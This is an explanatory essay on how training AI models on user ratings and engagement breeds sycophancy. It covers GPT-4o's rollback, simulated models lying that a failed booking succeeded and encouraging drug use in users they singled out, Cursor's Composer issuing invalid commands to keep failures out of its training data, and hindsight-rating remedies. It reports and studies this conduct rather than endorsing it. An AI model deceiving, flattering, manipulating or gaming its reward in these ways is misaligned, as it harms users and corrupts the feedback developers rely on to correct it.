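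Tests before release had not revealed the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release because users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

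We can't tell from this episode how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI altered several things at once. But it shows that an A/B test can fail even when it solves the selection problem. OpenAI compared the two versions on real users, but it measured success by whether users liked the answers, and the new version was better at getting people to like them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported more extreme behaviour in small open models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without them seeing it. They gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

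In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did.

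Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking but led it to talk users out of making one.

Language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The results therefore show what training on user feedback can produce, but not how often this happens in real products. The problems observed in real products are milder. In Meta's live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight scored 16% lower on helpfulness and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. A version that gave hearts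 a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and lost only 4% in helpfulness.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

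Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. This is plausible for programmers, who still need working code after the agent has asked its questions. The argument is less reassuring when users enjoy the trick, as many did in the test of GPT-4o.

Research in 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond one company and one kind of feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, among real conversations that users rated, those that might disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up than the others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that how strongly a reward model favours agreement with the user predicts whether training will make a model more or less sycophantic. A developer could therefore check for the problem before training.

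Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that training can make a model more sycophantic when the judge's instructions describe supportiveness or courtesy as validating and deferring to the user. The paper doesn't claim that every instruction to be supportive has this effect.

### What people do and what they say they want

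Even when a model isn't changing its users, their behaviour may be a poor guide to what they want. Social media companies have faced this problem for longer than AI developers. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking of posts with a chronological list. Twitter ranked posts by the engagement they were likely to get, such as clicks, shares and likes. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results later.

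Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking showed people more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. The study also tested a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It reduced anger and hostility but may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. Using stated preferences may therefore not remove the bias towards agreement that appears in thumbs ratings.

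A reply can be a sign of dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later study of the same network under its new name, found that the ranking favoured posts that conflicted with many users' values, especially Democrats' values. One possible reason is that Democrats often replied to posts they objected to, and the ranking counted those replies as interest and showed them more such posts. The study's data fit this explanation but don't prove it. A follow-up question to a chatbot is just as ambiguous, because the answer may have been interesting or unclear.

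Users who understand how a system learns can try to correct it through their behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who can decide whether to start on something but not how long they spend on it. Suppose tempting content holds the user for 10 minutes and valuable content for 5. A system that maximises time will keep offering the tempting content unless the user refuses it more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later, so only users who look far enough ahead will do it. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, makes correcting the system much easier.

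Once users behave this way, their behaviour is partly a message to the developer. The developer can learn more from it about what users want, but users can also use the same signals to mislead the developer.

### Ratings given in hindsight

A developer can reduce the influence of a persuasive answer by asking for a rating after its consequences are known. The method in *RLHS* simulates the consequences and shows them to the evaluator. The simulation doesn't depend on what the model told the user about the outcome, so the model can't improve its ratings by giving the user false hopes. The ratings may still be biased if the simulation is inaccurate.

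To test the method on people, the researchers recruited 200 participants for a shopping task. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about three products only by asking a chatbot. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants decided whether to buy and then rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The researchers scored a purchase that met the requirement between 0 and 1, depending on its price, a purchase that didn't at −1, and no purchase at 0.

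| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have preferred the worse model by a small margin. Participants who used that model would have done better on average by buying nothing. The model had learned to make false claims about the products, and participants' immediate ratings of it did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen.

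The task made choices unusually easy to judge in hindsight. Participants had one clear requirement, and the researchers could tell them at once whether a product met it. But people who bought nothing received no new information, so they couldn't find out whether they had missed a good product. A person who follows advice about a career or a relationship may wait years for the result and never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

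Another option is to wait longer for real behaviour, which is consistent with OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues studied whether new Meta AI users were still active in their second week. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, after adjusting for how much the person used the chatbot that day. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and they warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual answers. Retention can also mislead, since people may return to a chatbot because they have come to depend on it.

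### Where the data come close

Settling payments requires data that reveal the relevant fact, have errors the developer understands, and don't depend on how persuasive the model is. Program tests meet these conditions well. A developer can run the same tests on code from several models, including models it never released, and a model's description of its code doesn't affect whether the code passes. But tests can miss security flaws, and they don't measure whether other programmers will find the code easy to maintain. Cursor's records of accepted edits are weaker evidence than tests because they depend on what programmers notice.

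When a developer can run the tests before choosing a model, though, it needs little evidence from raters about whether the code works. Payments settled later are most useful when the developer must act before it knows the facts.

Forecasts fit this description better. Suppose raters disagree about whether a regulator will withdraw a medicine within a year, and the developer must decide now how the model should discuss it. After a year, everyone can see what the regulator did, and the developer's choice of model won't have affected it. If the regulator's decision is the only uncertain fact that matters, the developer observes the state exactly and can make honesty optimal for the raters. The exception is a forecast that affects the event, as a widely used model's prediction of a bank run might.

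Medical facts fall in between. A clinical study can settle whether two medicines interact, and its result doesn't depend on what users thought of the model's answer. Chat records are much weaker evidence, because people who come to harm may stop using the model or never connect the harm with its advice. The payments to the hospitals in the earlier example would work if they depended on the study, but could fail if they depended on thumbs ratings.

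No later event will reveal the right answer to a question of value, such as how blunt a model should be or whether it should repeat an offensive joke. This doesn't matter if raters don't care about one another's tastes. If they do, clicks and return visits can't substitute for such an event, because they don't show whether people reported their wishes truthfully.

Long-term effects are the hardest case. Heavy use of a model might weaken people's writing or change whom they trust. These changes could in principle appear in later data, but they would take years to do so and would have many other causes. Bergemann and colleagues note that a designer can collect an expected payment at the start and adjust it when the data arrive, which would help with raters who have since left. It would not help the developer work out which of the many models released in the meantime had caused the change. Users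 might also want different things by then, partly because of those models, and the developer would have to decide whether to judge the outcome by their old preferences or their new ones.
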